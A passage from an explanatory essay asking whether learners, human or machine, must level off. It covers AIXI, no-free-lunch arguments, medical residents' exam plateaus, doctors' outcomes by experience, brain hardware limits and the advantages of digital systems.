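Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but another agent can still do better in a particular environment, as Genewein and colleagues explain. If one of two identical doors leads to a reward and the other locks forever, an agent that happens to prefer the correct door will do better there, but worse in the environment where the doors are reversed.

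On this scale, intelligence has a ceiling, which AIXI reaches. Nobody can calculate how far below it humans are, because neither AIXI nor the score is computable. The score may also not measure what people care about. Any single environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1000), so an agent could master it without noticeably raising its score.

The score also depends on the choice of programming language, since a program may be short in one language and long in another. This choice could matter to any learner with limited experience, because a 10,000-bit program for translating one language to another could add 14,000 to the bound on the number of mistakes. Theorists often treat the choice as unimportant because the translation program has a fixed length, so the addition makes no difference over an infinite sequence.

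According to Genewein and colleagues, some computable algorithms approximate AIXI and provably improve with more computing power. In the brute-force versions, each equal step in intelligence requires far more resources than the last, and even the more refined versions remain impractical.

They are more hopeful about large neural networks. A network that learns to predict a huge, varied body of text also learns to compress it, which they consider a limited approximation to Solomonoff's method. Adding planning to such a predictor would follow AIXI's general design. They see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to reaching superintelligence this way, but consider the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. Calling a network an approximation to AIXI leaves open how close it is and how much computing power each further improvement would take.

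### Must a fast learner be narrow?

Hall also describes an argument that any learner fast enough to be useful would have to be narrow, so no practical learner could be universal. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the same examples. A stronger bias speeds up learning, but it also restricts what the learner can learn and makes it more likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution.

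The no-free-lunch theorem gives this argument a mathematical form. Averaged over all conceivable worlds, no learner is better than any other at predicting cases it has not seen. Suppose three yes-or-no questions describe each case, which makes eight possible cases, and the learner knows the labels of five. The other three can be labeled in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, every method of prediction gets 1.5 of the three right on average, the same as guessing.

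The usual reply is that the real world is not a random choice from all conceivable worlds. Similar digits tend to have the same label, and the same physical laws hold from one day to the next. Bousquet and colleagues similarly criticise worst-case theory because real data is rarely worst-case and practical learning can be much faster than the theory predicts. David Hume's objection that people expect the world to remain orderly only because it has been orderly so far applies to all learning, including human learning, so it gives no reason to expect a limit near the human level.

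The argument also omits the difference between disfavouring an explanation and excluding it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* illustrates exclusion with a formula from Pierre-Simon Laplace. After a million ravens, all black, the formula gives a probability of 1,000,001 in 1,000,002 that the next raven is black. Yet the probability that all ravens in an unlimited supply are black remains zero, because Laplace's method gave that hypothesis a probability of zero at the start, and no amount of evidence can raise it.

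Solomonoff's method is strongly biased toward simple explanations but gives every computable explanation some weight. It learns simple things quickly and complicated things slowly. So a bias can speed up learning without restricting what can be learned, at least when computing power is unlimited.

Part of the objection still holds when computing power is limited. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised algorithm may outperform AIXI on a particular set of tests, and expect AIXI to do better only when the range of tasks is broad enough. A practical general learner needs a bias that suits the real world across many subjects and is practical to compute. Neither the no-free-lunch theorem nor Solomonoff's method settles whether a single algorithm can have such a bias.

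### A proof that gains must shrink

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that the gains from enlarging AI models must eventually approach zero. The proof concerns a series of ever larger systems and a fixed set of tasks, each with a fixed probability of being drawn. A system's capability is the probability that it can solve a task drawn this way. The proof assumes that each system can solve every task its predecessor could.

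Capability never falls from one system to the next and, as a probability, cannot exceed 1. It must therefore approach a limit, so the gains add up to a finite total. Infinitely many gains can have a finite total only if they shrink toward zero.

This result follows from scoring capability as a share of a fixed total. Such a score flattens near its maximum even if the systems are improving as fast as ever, just as the win percentage flattened for the player whose Elo rating kept climbing. The few remaining tasks might also be the most valuable, such as curing the hardest diseases.

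Under the theorem, gains can grow for a long time before they shrink. A learner that starts with no tasks solved could double its gain at each step, from 0.1 percent of tasks at the first step to 25.6 percent at the ninth. Doubling again at the tenth step would be impossible because it would bring the total above 100 percent.

Both assumptions are open to question, because AI models can lose old skills as they learn new ones, and people may think of new tasks once the old ones become easy. Majumdar suggests studying task collections that change as systems improve. He also derives a limit on the size of each gain on prediction tasks, but the limit applies to an idealised predictor similar to Solomonoff's.

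Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem does not show where the limit is. Suppose each gain is half the previous one. A series of systems that rises from solving 50 percent of the tasks to 75 and then 87.5 would approach 100 percent, while one that rises from 50 to 55 and then 57.5 would never reach 60. Majumdar's proof would hold whether the best human groups could solve 1 percent of the tasks or 99 percent.

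## The objection that human performance levels off

A learner need not have a ceiling in theory, but the examples in the previous section were either narrow or impossible to run exactly. People are real learners with broad abilities, and they stop improving.

Hall calls the broadest form of the objection "the argument from animals", though he goes on to reject it. Many animals learn, and some teach, as cats do when they house-train their kittens. But chimpanzees will never build an artificial chimpanzee, because there is a limit to the concepts they can form. People are animals too. They learn rapidly in childhood, in phases such as the one for language, but by adulthood these phases have ended and their understanding of the world is stable. Nobody's intelligence grows exponentially. No known intelligence improves without limit, so anyone who thinks one could must show how it would work.

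If the argument is right, it undermines two premises of the case for superintelligence. Premise 1, that someone can build a broad learner that keeps improving, would lose its best supporting example. The extra experience in premise 2 would be useless, because a flat learning curve stays flat even if the learner runs faster, lives longer or is copied a thousand times. Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation for the plateau, since doctors and professional chess players practise for decades with a great deal at stake. Hall himself wonders whether a person freed from slow learning and early death might still become too set in his ways to learn more.

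### Doctors in training

Residents are qualified doctors training in a specialty. In the United States they sit an exam in it every year, so their average scores by year of training form something like a learning curve. Because residents are adults, their gains can't be explained by growing up, as schoolchildren's might be. Scott Alexander, then a psychiatry resident, collected scores from three specialties in Slate Star Codex's *Why Do Test Scores Plateau?* On his scales the average across all years of training is 500, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 100. WMed, a medical school in Michigan, gives the national averages for surgery in 2026.

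| Year of training | Internal medicine (approximate) | Psychiatry | Surgery | Surgery, answers correct | Surgery, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 425 | 412 | 399 | 62% | 391 |
| 2 | 500 | 485 | 493 | 70% | 489 |
| 3 | 550 | 534 | 543 | 75% | 548 |
| 4 | – | 547 | 565 | 76% | 570 |
| 5 | – | – | 570 | 77% | 579 |

In Alexander's figures, surgeons gain 94 points between their first and second exams, but only 5 between their fourth and fifth. He estimates that a randomly chosen fourth-year has a 48 percent chance of knowing more surgery than the average fifth-year.

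Fifth-years still get almost a quarter of the questions wrong, so the exam's maximum score does not explain the plateau. Alexander also doubts that residents simply lose interest near the end. Third-years gain about 50 points in each of the three specialties, although internists are about to finish and surgeons have two years left. In his own programme, residents attended the same number of lectures every year.

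One reader objected that the scale itself creates the plateau. Its average is 500 by definition, so the average would not move even if every doctor in the country learned more. But scores could still rise steadily with each year of training. As Alexander replied, yearly averages of 400, 450, 500, 550 and 600 would fit the scale equally well. The share of correct answers also flattens.

The same reader made a better objection, that an exam can detect only the learning it covers. A doctor who studied the pituitary gland for 40 years might learn a great deal yet gain almost nothing on a general exam. Similarly, surgeons in their last years of training may be learning to operate, which a general exam would largely miss. *Using the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) global rating scale* reports that the ratings of ten surgical trainees at one hospital rose significantly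 with each year from the third to the fifth, the same period in which the American exam scores flatten. The group was small, and a rater who knows that a trainee is in her fifth year may expect her to be better, which could bias the rating.

Ratings can also level off because people reach the top of the scale. *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education* reports average ratings of 4.46 for second-year residents and between 4.90 and 4.99 for later years. Supervisors did not consider second- and third-years ready to work alone, even when they had rated them 5 or close to it, so they could still see a difference that the scale no longer recorded.

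### How much of the residents' plateau is real

How flat a learning curve looks depends partly on whether time is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Surgical residents usually start training in July and sit their exam each January, so they take it after about 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 years. Their experience triples between the first exam and the second, and their average score rises by 94 points. It triples again between the second and the fifth, and the average rises by 77. Much of the plateau therefore disappears on a logarithmic scale.

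Some of the flattening remains. At 94 points per tripling of experience, surgical residents should gain more than 20 points in their last year, but they gained 5 in Alexander's data and 9 in 2026. In an undated set of national averages from WMed, fifth-years scored 11 points lower than fourth-years. If medical school counts as experience, the flattening is harder to explain, because a resident's total experience less than doubles between the first exam and the last.

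Each year's average comes from different people, so a weak class can look like a decline. People leaving can also distort the averages. Suppose eight of ten first-years score 450 and the other two score 300, for an average of 420. If the two weakest leave, the average rises to 450 although nobody has learned anything. Alexander notes that many people do a single year of surgical training before moving to another field, though he does not know whether they sit the exam. If they do, their leaving may exaggerate the early gain, and the surgeons who stay may have learned even less than the table suggests.

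Residents may also stop trying. Some programmes put low scorers on probation or send them to remedial classes, while others ignore the results. One of Alexander's readers quoted a saying that American doctors study two months for the first of their three licensing exams, study two weeks for the second, and bring a number 2 pencil to the third. Someone who only needs to pass has little reason to become as good as possible. Residents in different specialties make equal gains in their third year, which is evidence against a sudden loss of effort before graduation, but they could all still lose interest gradually at about the same rate.

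### Doctors in practice

Patients' death rates reflect what people want from doctors better than exam scores do. *Association of hospitalist years of experience with mortality* (Goodwin, Salameh and colleagues, 2018) followed 3,860 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital inpatients, from their first year in the job. It used records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. In the first year, 10.50 percent of the hospitalists' patients died within 30 days of admission. In the second year, 9.97 percent did, and the odds of death changed little afterwards.

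Astral Codex Ten concludes from this that a doctor in her second year is about as good as she will ever be. But hospitalists have already completed medical school and residency before their "first year", so the measurements cover only the end of a long training.

Following the same doctors over time is a strength of the study. According to Frank (2018), in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 161*, up to 20 percent of hospitalists leave the job each year, and some use it as a step toward another career. If the best doctors left first, a simple comparison across years could look flat even while every doctor improved. Goodwin and colleagues avoided this problem by following only doctors who stayed for at least four years, although those who stay may learn differently from those who leave.

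Over longer periods, results may even get worse. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, compared 18,854 hospitalists treating 736,537 admissions. Hospitalists work in shifts, so which one treats a patient depends largely on when the patient arrives. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, 30-day death rates rose with the doctor's age:

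| Doctor's age | Patients who died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% |
| 50–59 | 11.3% |
| 60 and over | 12.1% |

The increase does not show that individual doctors deteriorate. Hospital medicine became a recognised specialty only in the 1990s, so many older doctors had trained for a different job. Tsugawa and colleagues say the increase could just as well come from training as from ageing. Among doctors with more than about 200 admissions a year, age made no detectable difference. Heavy practice may preserve skill, or doctors whose skills are fading may take on fewer patients.

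Older research supports the same conclusion but has the same weakness. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) gathered 62 studies of doctors' knowledge and quality of care. Performance fell as experience rose in 32 of them and improved on every outcome in only one. The review treated a doctor's age and years in practice as interchangeable, so it cannot separate the effects of experience and ageing. If practice raised a doctor's performance by one point a year and ageing lowered it by one, performance would stay flat even though the doctor never stopped learning. A machine that learned at the same rate but did not age would improve by the full point each year.

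But ageing is a poor explanation for why residents level off, or why hospitalists do so two years into the job. Astral Codex Ten also doubts that any decline in middle age could be large enough to cancel the benefit of twenty years of extra practice.

Experience helps in some medical work. *Association of mortality and physician experience in prehospital anaesthesia* examined 1,638 patients whom doctors new to the Finnish helicopter emergency service anaesthetised before they reached hospital, and grouped the patients by how many such cases their doctor had already handled. In the least experienced group 38 percent died within 30 days, against 26 percent in the most experienced. After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of death were about 40 percent lower in the most experienced group, though with a wide margin of error. A broader review, *Physicians' clinical experience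 and its association with healthcare quality*, found no clear link between experience and the overall quality of care, but found that more experienced doctors gave safer care, particularly in surgery.

The pattern by age is similar for surgeons and hospitalists. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* pooled studies and found that the death rate for patients of young surgeons was only about 2 percent higher than for patients of middle-aged surgeons. For patients of old surgeons, it was about 14 percent higher. By this measure, what surgeons learn between youth and middle age saves few additional lives.

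### Artists and chess players

Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Philip Hans Franses's finding that creative artists do their best work, on average, in their late thirties. If practice kept making artists better, their best work should come near the end of their careers.

An average age is weak evidence about the shape of the curve, though. Suppose artists work from 20 to 56 with no change in ability, and the quality of each work depends partly on luck. Each artist's best work is equally likely to come at any age in that range, so the average age is 38. Artists who improve until 38 and then decline could have the same average. Artists who die young also lower the figure, because they cannot do their best work at 60. The finding counts against a steady rise throughout a long career, but it does not show whether ability levels off early or rises and then declines.

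Chess players typically improve quickly when young, peak around their thirties and decline slowly from middle age. Chess ratings have no maximum, so a cap on the scale cannot explain the plateau. But a rating measures a player's strength only relative to other players, so if she and all her opponents improve by the same amount, their ratings stay the same. A player whose rating has not changed in twenty years may therefore be much better than she was, and only computers or records of her old games could show it.

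### Practice in the laboratory

In laboratory studies of practice, the time people need for a task usually falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, a pattern psychologists call the power law of practice. The law has the same form as the one for a machine's removable error, A·n^(−α), but here n is the number of attempts and A is the time the first one takes. If the first attempt takes 100 seconds and α is 0.3, the tenth takes about 50 seconds and the hundredth about 25.

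| Attempts | Time per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds |
| 10 | 50 seconds |
| 100 | 25 seconds |
| 1,000 | 12.6 seconds |
| 10,000 | 6.3 seconds |
| 100,000 | 3.2 seconds |

The first ten attempts cut the time by 50 seconds, while the ten leading up to the 10,000th cut it by about two thousandths of a second. At 20 attempts a day, a person would reach 10,000 in about a year and a half and need another 12 years to halve the time again.

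But a learner on this curve never reaches a plateau. She is limited only by how little she can practice in a lifetime. A machine with the same curve and a thousand times as much practice would be about eight times as fast. In such cases the objection should be that people learn slowly, which concerns premise 3 rather than premise 1. A real curve must still flatten eventually, because nobody can press a key faster than a finger can move.

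Some laboratory plateaus are real but temporary. Bryan and Harter's telegraph learners, for example, stalled for a time in receiving messages but not in sending them. Averages can hide such stalls. If a hundred learners each leap from beginner to expert overnight, but on different days, the group's average rises smoothly. The residents' averages could likewise combine doctors who were still improving in their fifth year with others who had stopped improving long before.

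### Why most people have not reached the maximum

Most people stop improving well before they are as good as anyone can be, so a limit on possible skill does not explain why they stop. Astral Codex Ten points out that a writer who stops improving at 35 is usually nowhere near as good as Shakespeare. Similarly, a chess player who has been stuck at a rating of 1,500 for twenty years still has a great deal to learn. Leaving draws aside, she could expect to lose nearly 1,800 games to an opponent rated 2,800 for every one she won, and the best players in the world are rated above that.

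Doctors also differ from one another. Alexander knew psychiatrists who scored in the high 600s or low 700s every year, far above the final-year average of 547. In 2026, WMed's fifth-year surgeons averaged 612, 33 points above the national figure. That gap is larger than the 31 points between the average third-year and fifth-year, although WMed may have admitted stronger candidates.

Such differences continue after training and affect patients. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 American internists and nearly 900,000 of their patients. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on a medical knowledge exam were less likely to receive low-value treatments and tests.

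Other people's success shows that a task leaves room for improvement, but a stuck chess player might still have a personal limit well below the champion's. Stronger evidence would come from people who had levelled off and then improved. *Top Three Learning Platforms for Orthopaedic In-Training Knowledge Produce Different Results* tested residents in orthopaedic surgery before and after they used commercial study programs. Before using them, residents in their second, third and fourth years averaged 72.6, 74.2 and 75.3 percent, a typical plateau. Afterwards the third-years averaged 79.0 percent and the fourth-years 80.6, so they apparently had not reached their limit. However, second-years gained only 1.1 points, and taking a similar test twice may account for part of the improvement.

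*The surgical knowledge growth curve* found that surgical residents who completed more practice questions scored higher on their exam. More motivated or capable residents may choose to do more questions, so this does not prove that the questions raised their scores. The result is still consistent with the idea that many residents level off before reaching their limit.

Hospital death rates are an exception. *Variation in Length of Stay and Outcomes among Hospitalized Patients* (Goodwin, Lin and colleagues, 2012) compared 1,099 hospitalists in Texas who had treated 131,710 patients. The doctors differed significantly in how long they kept patients in hospital and where they sent them afterwards, but very little in how many of their patients died within 30 days. No group of doctors had a far lower death rate than the rest, so hospitalists may be near the best that any doctor can do for such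 patients with the treatments available. They may instead all have the same shortcomings, and comparing them with each other cannot show which explanation is right.

The argument from better performers also does not apply to the best human in a field. A world chess champion has no stronger human to learn from, so only a comparison with something other than a human can show whether better play is possible.

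### What the objection establishes

The evidence supports a real plateau. Medical residents' exam scores flatten more than a logarithmic axis can explain, and the residents are too young for ageing to matter much. Among hospitalists followed over several years, patients' death rate fell once and then hardly changed.

Not every learner stops improving. The nearest-neighbour rule is narrow, but its error keeps approaching the lowest possible. Hall concedes that his own argument generalises from brains and machines that fall short of universality, so it is weak evidence about a universal learner. That is fair, but it is no reason to think that anyone can build one.

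The number of people who level off adds less weight to the objection than it seems to, because they all share one kind of brain. Other animals' brains have a common ancestry with ours, so the evidence comes from a few related designs rather than billions of independent trials. Even with the same kind of brain, people level off at very different points in different occupations. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Sotala attributes much of the difference to the feedback each job provides.

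Whether another kind of learner would also level off depends on why people do. Alexander's best guess is that residents eventually forget as much each day as they learn. If so, a machine with a better memory would pass them. If they instead run out of unfamiliar cases, a machine that could study the records of every hospital would keep improving for longer. But if hospitalists already save nearly every patient whom current medicine can save, a machine treating the same patients with the same medicine would level off where they do.

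## Limits of hardware: the size, speed and energy of the brain

On the hardware account, human intelligence levels off where it does because a brain must fit through a birth canal, run on food and send its signals along slow nerve fibres. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* proposes judging human intelligence on a scale from zero to what is physically possible. People seem highly intelligent compared with other primates but may be low on that scale. If so, a learner with more memory and faster parts could level off much higher, even if it learned in the same way.

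### The brain in figures

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses 15 to 25 watts, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the usual figure of 86 billion neurons to the brains of four men. Another group used the same method on five women and found an average of 67 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. With samples this small, the true average could be anywhere from about 61 to 99 billion.

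*Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* estimates that each neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, connects to others at about 7,000 points called synapses, and that more than 150,000 kilometres of insulated fibre run through the brain. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) points out that signals in the brain travel more slowly than sound, whereas signals in a computer approach the speed of light. Light is nearly 900,000 times as fast as sound.

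Nobody knows how much computation the brain performs. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations a second, and *Artificial Stupidity* cites an upper estimate of 10^17.

Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for about seven items. This may limit people's ability to imagine how a situation will unfold. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that such mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor in Klein's research forecast Poland's move to a market economy fairly well using inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He overestimated how fast unemployment would rise, because he had not allowed for the government's reluctance to close failing factories. With a larger working memory, he might have included that too.

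Long-term memory seems to have far more capacity. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiply about 10^14 synapses by 5 bits each to get an upper bound of 50 to 60 terabytes. They estimate that a person who took in 10 bits a second nonstop for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* gives a far lower estimate of the brain's capacity, roughly 3 to 30 gigabytes, but most of that range would still be enough to hold what that person learned. If these figures are roughly right, running out of memory is not why people stop improving.

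### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second comes from measuring how fast people act, perceive and memorise. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist copying English makes about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so she transmits about 10 bits a second. She slows down sharply when copying random letters, which each carry more information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that hitting a key slightly harder adds no information because it does not change the text.

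Slow fingers are not the reason. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so a competitor who studies it for 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or about 12 a second. Other activities give similar rates:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
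| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |

The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly everything the eye detects.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of a person's information. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe this objection but still use the figure for language, reading and deliberate choice. Sauerbrei himself called the result for conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The limit therefore covers most of the work discussed here, though perhaps not the movements of a surgeon's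 hands. Unconscious learning could also add to the 4 gigabytes, but Zheng and Meister know of no convincing account of how it would add much.

Zheng and Meister doubt that weak hardware causes this slowness. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, the same rate as a person's entire behaviour. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decision-making, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies, yet even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

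Zheng and Meister suggest that brains evolved to steer one body, which can go to only one place at a time, and that people think one thought at a time as a result. If they are right, the bottleneck comes from how the brain is organised, and a larger brain with the same organisation might think no faster. This is a conjecture, and Meister told Scientific American that people's inability to think many thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery".

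### Why a larger brain costs more

A larger brain needs more food. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that energy use per neuron varied by only 40 percent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she estimates that a brain uses 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. The human brain, with 86 billion neurons, therefore uses 516 kilocalories a day, about a quarter of what the body uses. Doubling the number of neurons would roughly double this, to more than 1,000 kilocalories.

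Herculano-Houzel's measurements of primate brains imply that doubling the neurons in the cortex also makes its long-distance fibres about 18 percent longer. Their average thickness hardly changes, so signals take about 18 percent longer to arrive. The share of neurons with a long-distance fibre falls by about 10 percent, which leaves distant regions less closely connected.

Thicker fibres would carry signals faster, but they take up more space. In insulated fibres, speed is roughly proportional to thickness, so a fibre that is 18 percent longer must also be 18 percent thicker to keep the same travel time. That gives it about 65 percent more volume. The extra volume pushes the brain's parts further apart, so the fibres have to be longer still. Communication in the human cortex already uses 35 times as much energy as computation, according to Xie and Alanwar.

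Nearly all the energy a brain uses ends up as heat. If a brain doubles in volume while keeping its shape, it produces about twice as much heat, but its surface grows by only 59 percent. Blood carries most of the heat away, so the larger brain needs more blood flow, and the extra vessels take up room.

A baby's head also has to fit through the mother's pelvis. Human babies are born with brains less than a third of adult size, and their families have to provide the food for the rest of the growth. When a child's brain is forming connections fastest, it uses more than 60 percent of the energy the body consumes at rest, according to *From fossils to mind*. A larger brain would probably mean a harder birth, a longer childhood or both, and parents who feed each child for longer can raise fewer children.

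### Where natural selection stopped

Natural selection favours a larger brain only while the benefits to survival and reproduction outweigh these disadvantages. Another billion neurons would use 6 kilocalories a day. If they helped a forager find only 5 more kilocalories a day, selection would, other things being equal, favour people without them, even if those people were slightly less intelligent. The evolution of larger brains can therefore stop far below any limit on what a brain could do.

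Herculano-Houzel thinks food was the main constraint on brain size. By her estimates, our ancestors' brains grew from around 30 billion neurons in early species to about 62 billion in *Homo erectus* and 86 billion today. The roughly 60 billion neurons added since an ape-like ancestor use 360 kilocalories a day, probably more than a great ape could add to its diet. She suggests that cooking made this growth possible, because cooked food is quicker to eat and provides more energy.

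*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes this. The calculations behind the cooking theory used feeding rates from ten primate species that live mostly on plants, and left out the meat and fat that early humans may have eaten. But on either view, the brain size that early humans could sustain depended on the local food supply, which has no obvious connection to the highest possible intelligence.

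The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg developed this reasoning in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). For any proposed improvement to human beings, they suggest asking why evolution has not already made it. Sometimes the trade-offs have changed, as when food was scarce for our ancestors but is plentiful now. The improvement may also help with something people value that did little for reproduction, such as proving theorems. Or evolution may have had no way to reach it through small changes that were each useful. In any of these cases, engineers might be able to make an improvement that evolution did not.

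In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig describe a different kind of limit, in which more of one mental ability can mean less of another. Stimulants can help people who have trouble concentrating but may impair those who already concentrate well, and people with extraordinary memories may be troubled by unwanted memories. A machine with unlimited electricity might still face such trade-offs, since any learner has to balance concentrating on one thing against noticing others.

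Zheng and Meister think 10 bits a second was enough because our ancestors lived where dangers and opportunities changed slowly. This explains why there was no selection pressure for more speed, but it does not show how hard more speed would have been to evolve.

### Does more brain bring more ability?

Comparisons between species suggest that larger brains support greater intelligence. Among primates, absolute brain size predicts mental ability better than brain size relative to the body. Gorillas, for instance, outperform capuchin monkeys, whose brains are larger for their bodies but much smaller overall. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a chimpanzee has 28 billion neurons, about a third of the human number, and argues that people's abilities may come simply from having so many neurons.

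The comparison works less well outside the primates. In 2013 she expected the human brain to have more neurons than any other animal's, but her group later counted 257 billion in an African elephant. Nearly all of these were in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps control movement. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion, compared with an average of about 16 billion in people, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. This would fit the theory if neurons in the cortex are what matter, but Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that a pilot whale's cortex has 37 billion, more than twice the human number.

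Even between humans and chimpanzees, brain size may explain only part of the difference in ability. Sotala reports an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that natural selection can change brain size quickly, so if larger brains were enough, chimpanzee-like ancestors should have become human much sooner. Yudkowsky infers that the brain's algorithms also improved. He adds that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so a huge gain in ability did not require a similarly large increase in hardware.

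Among humans, the link between brain size and intelligence is modest. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) pooled 88 studies of brain volume and intelligence test scores and found a correlation of 0.24. At that correlation, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average, or larger than those of about 84 percent of the population, would on average score less than 4 IQ points above the mean. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points in the whole population and would still be about 14.6 among people with brains of the same size, so almost all the variation in scores must have other causes.

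Volume is a crude measure of hardware, though. Of the five women's brains Goriely discusses, the lightest (1,014 grams) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion. The number of neurons in the cortex can differ by a factor of two between individuals. If the number of neurons matters for intelligence, the correlation between intelligence and brain volume could understate how much. This is hard to test because the counting methods work only on dead brains.

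Training can produce far larger differences. A chess champion may have a brain the same size as that of a player stuck at a rating of 1,500 and still win almost every game, so overall brain size need not explain any of the gap between them.

### What fixed hardware cannot explain

Hardware explains how high people can get better than it explains when they stop improving. Memory champions train for years, yet the record for memorising a deck of cards, nearly 13 seconds in 2018, is still within a factor of two of 10 bits a second. Even the best-trained people are far slower than a computer at this task. We would expect all trained people to share a limit if it came from the brain they have in common, though the cause could be the brain's organisation as well as its size and speed.

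The plateau in a surgeon's exam scores does not look like a hardware limit. Her brain is essentially the same in her fifth year of training, when her scores barely rise, as in her first, when they rise quickly. The third- and fourth-year orthopaedic residents described earlier were already levelling off, yet they scored higher after using commercial study programs, which should not have helped if they had reached the limit of their brains.

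People also find ways around fixed limits. Xie and Alanwar explain that chess masters can remember a whole board, although working memory holds only about seven items, because they see familiar groups of pieces as single items. Someone who has stopped improving may therefore need a better way to group what she sees, which she could learn through practice or teaching.

The exceptions are skills that run into a physical limit. A typist may stop improving because her fingers cannot move faster. For most other skills, something besides hardware, such as forgetting or a lack of useful feedback, must explain why progress stops after a few years.

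### What changes in a machine

If hardware sets the human level of intelligence, machines should not be limited to that level. Engineers can add memory and processors without fitting them into a skull, and can supply far more energy than a forager could get from food. Brain volume a little more than doubled over the roughly two million years between *Homo habilis* and modern humans. The computing power that developers use for the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold every year for the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. Computers face physical limits too, but these are far beyond what a 20-watt brain can do.

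Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, each of which grows with computing power. The human limits in the last column come from the figures above and from ordinary experience.

| Advantage | What it allows | Human limit |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds | Reading at 28–45 bits a second |
| Processing speed | Faster thinking, or more thinking in parallel | One deliberate line of thought at a time |
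| Memory | A far larger working memory, and memorising much of the internet | About seven items in working memory |
| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps even while running | One brain for life |
| Exact copying | Duplicating a system along with everything it has learned | Each child starts again |
| Sharing of experience | Exchanging records, or the learning signals themselves | Speaking at about 39 bits a second |

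They conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau near the human level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. This qualification matters because several of the advantages mainly benefit groups. Sotala cites Bostrom's distinction between a superintelligence that is only faster than people, one made up of many smaller minds, and one whose thinking is qualitatively better. More processors and exact copies lead fairly directly to the first two but do not guarantee the third.

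Digital systems also have disadvantages. Analogue hardware like the brain's could in principle use less energy. A system may also learn less from a record of another system's decisions than from making its own, because watching does not always reveal what caused the result. Genewein and colleagues discuss the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication forces people to form deep, simplified models of the world. A machine that can take in everything might never need to form such models. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of these models anyway, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

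A direct test of the hardware account would be to enlarge a learner without changing its design or data and see whether its plateau rises. Nobody can do this with a person, and even a simulated brain might not benefit from a bigger computer. Sotala points out that giving the computer more memory would not enlarge the simulated brain's working memory. Working memory may depend on how well the brain's networks separate relevant information from irrelevant, and an engineer would have to change those networks to improve it.

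## Limits of design: forgetting, interference and lost plasticity

Human long-term memory probably has far more room than anyone fills, yet people forget much of what they study. On the design account, people level off because of how the brain learns. Unused memories may fade, new learning may damage old memories, and the brain may become harder to change with age. If so, a machine of the same size that learned differently might keep improving.

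### Decay and interference

Scott Alexander earned a degree in obstetrics in 2012. He wrote in Slate Star Codex that five years later he remembered little of it beyond a vague feeling that a comic about the subject was not quite accurate. He still remembered a lot of psychiatry, which he used every day.

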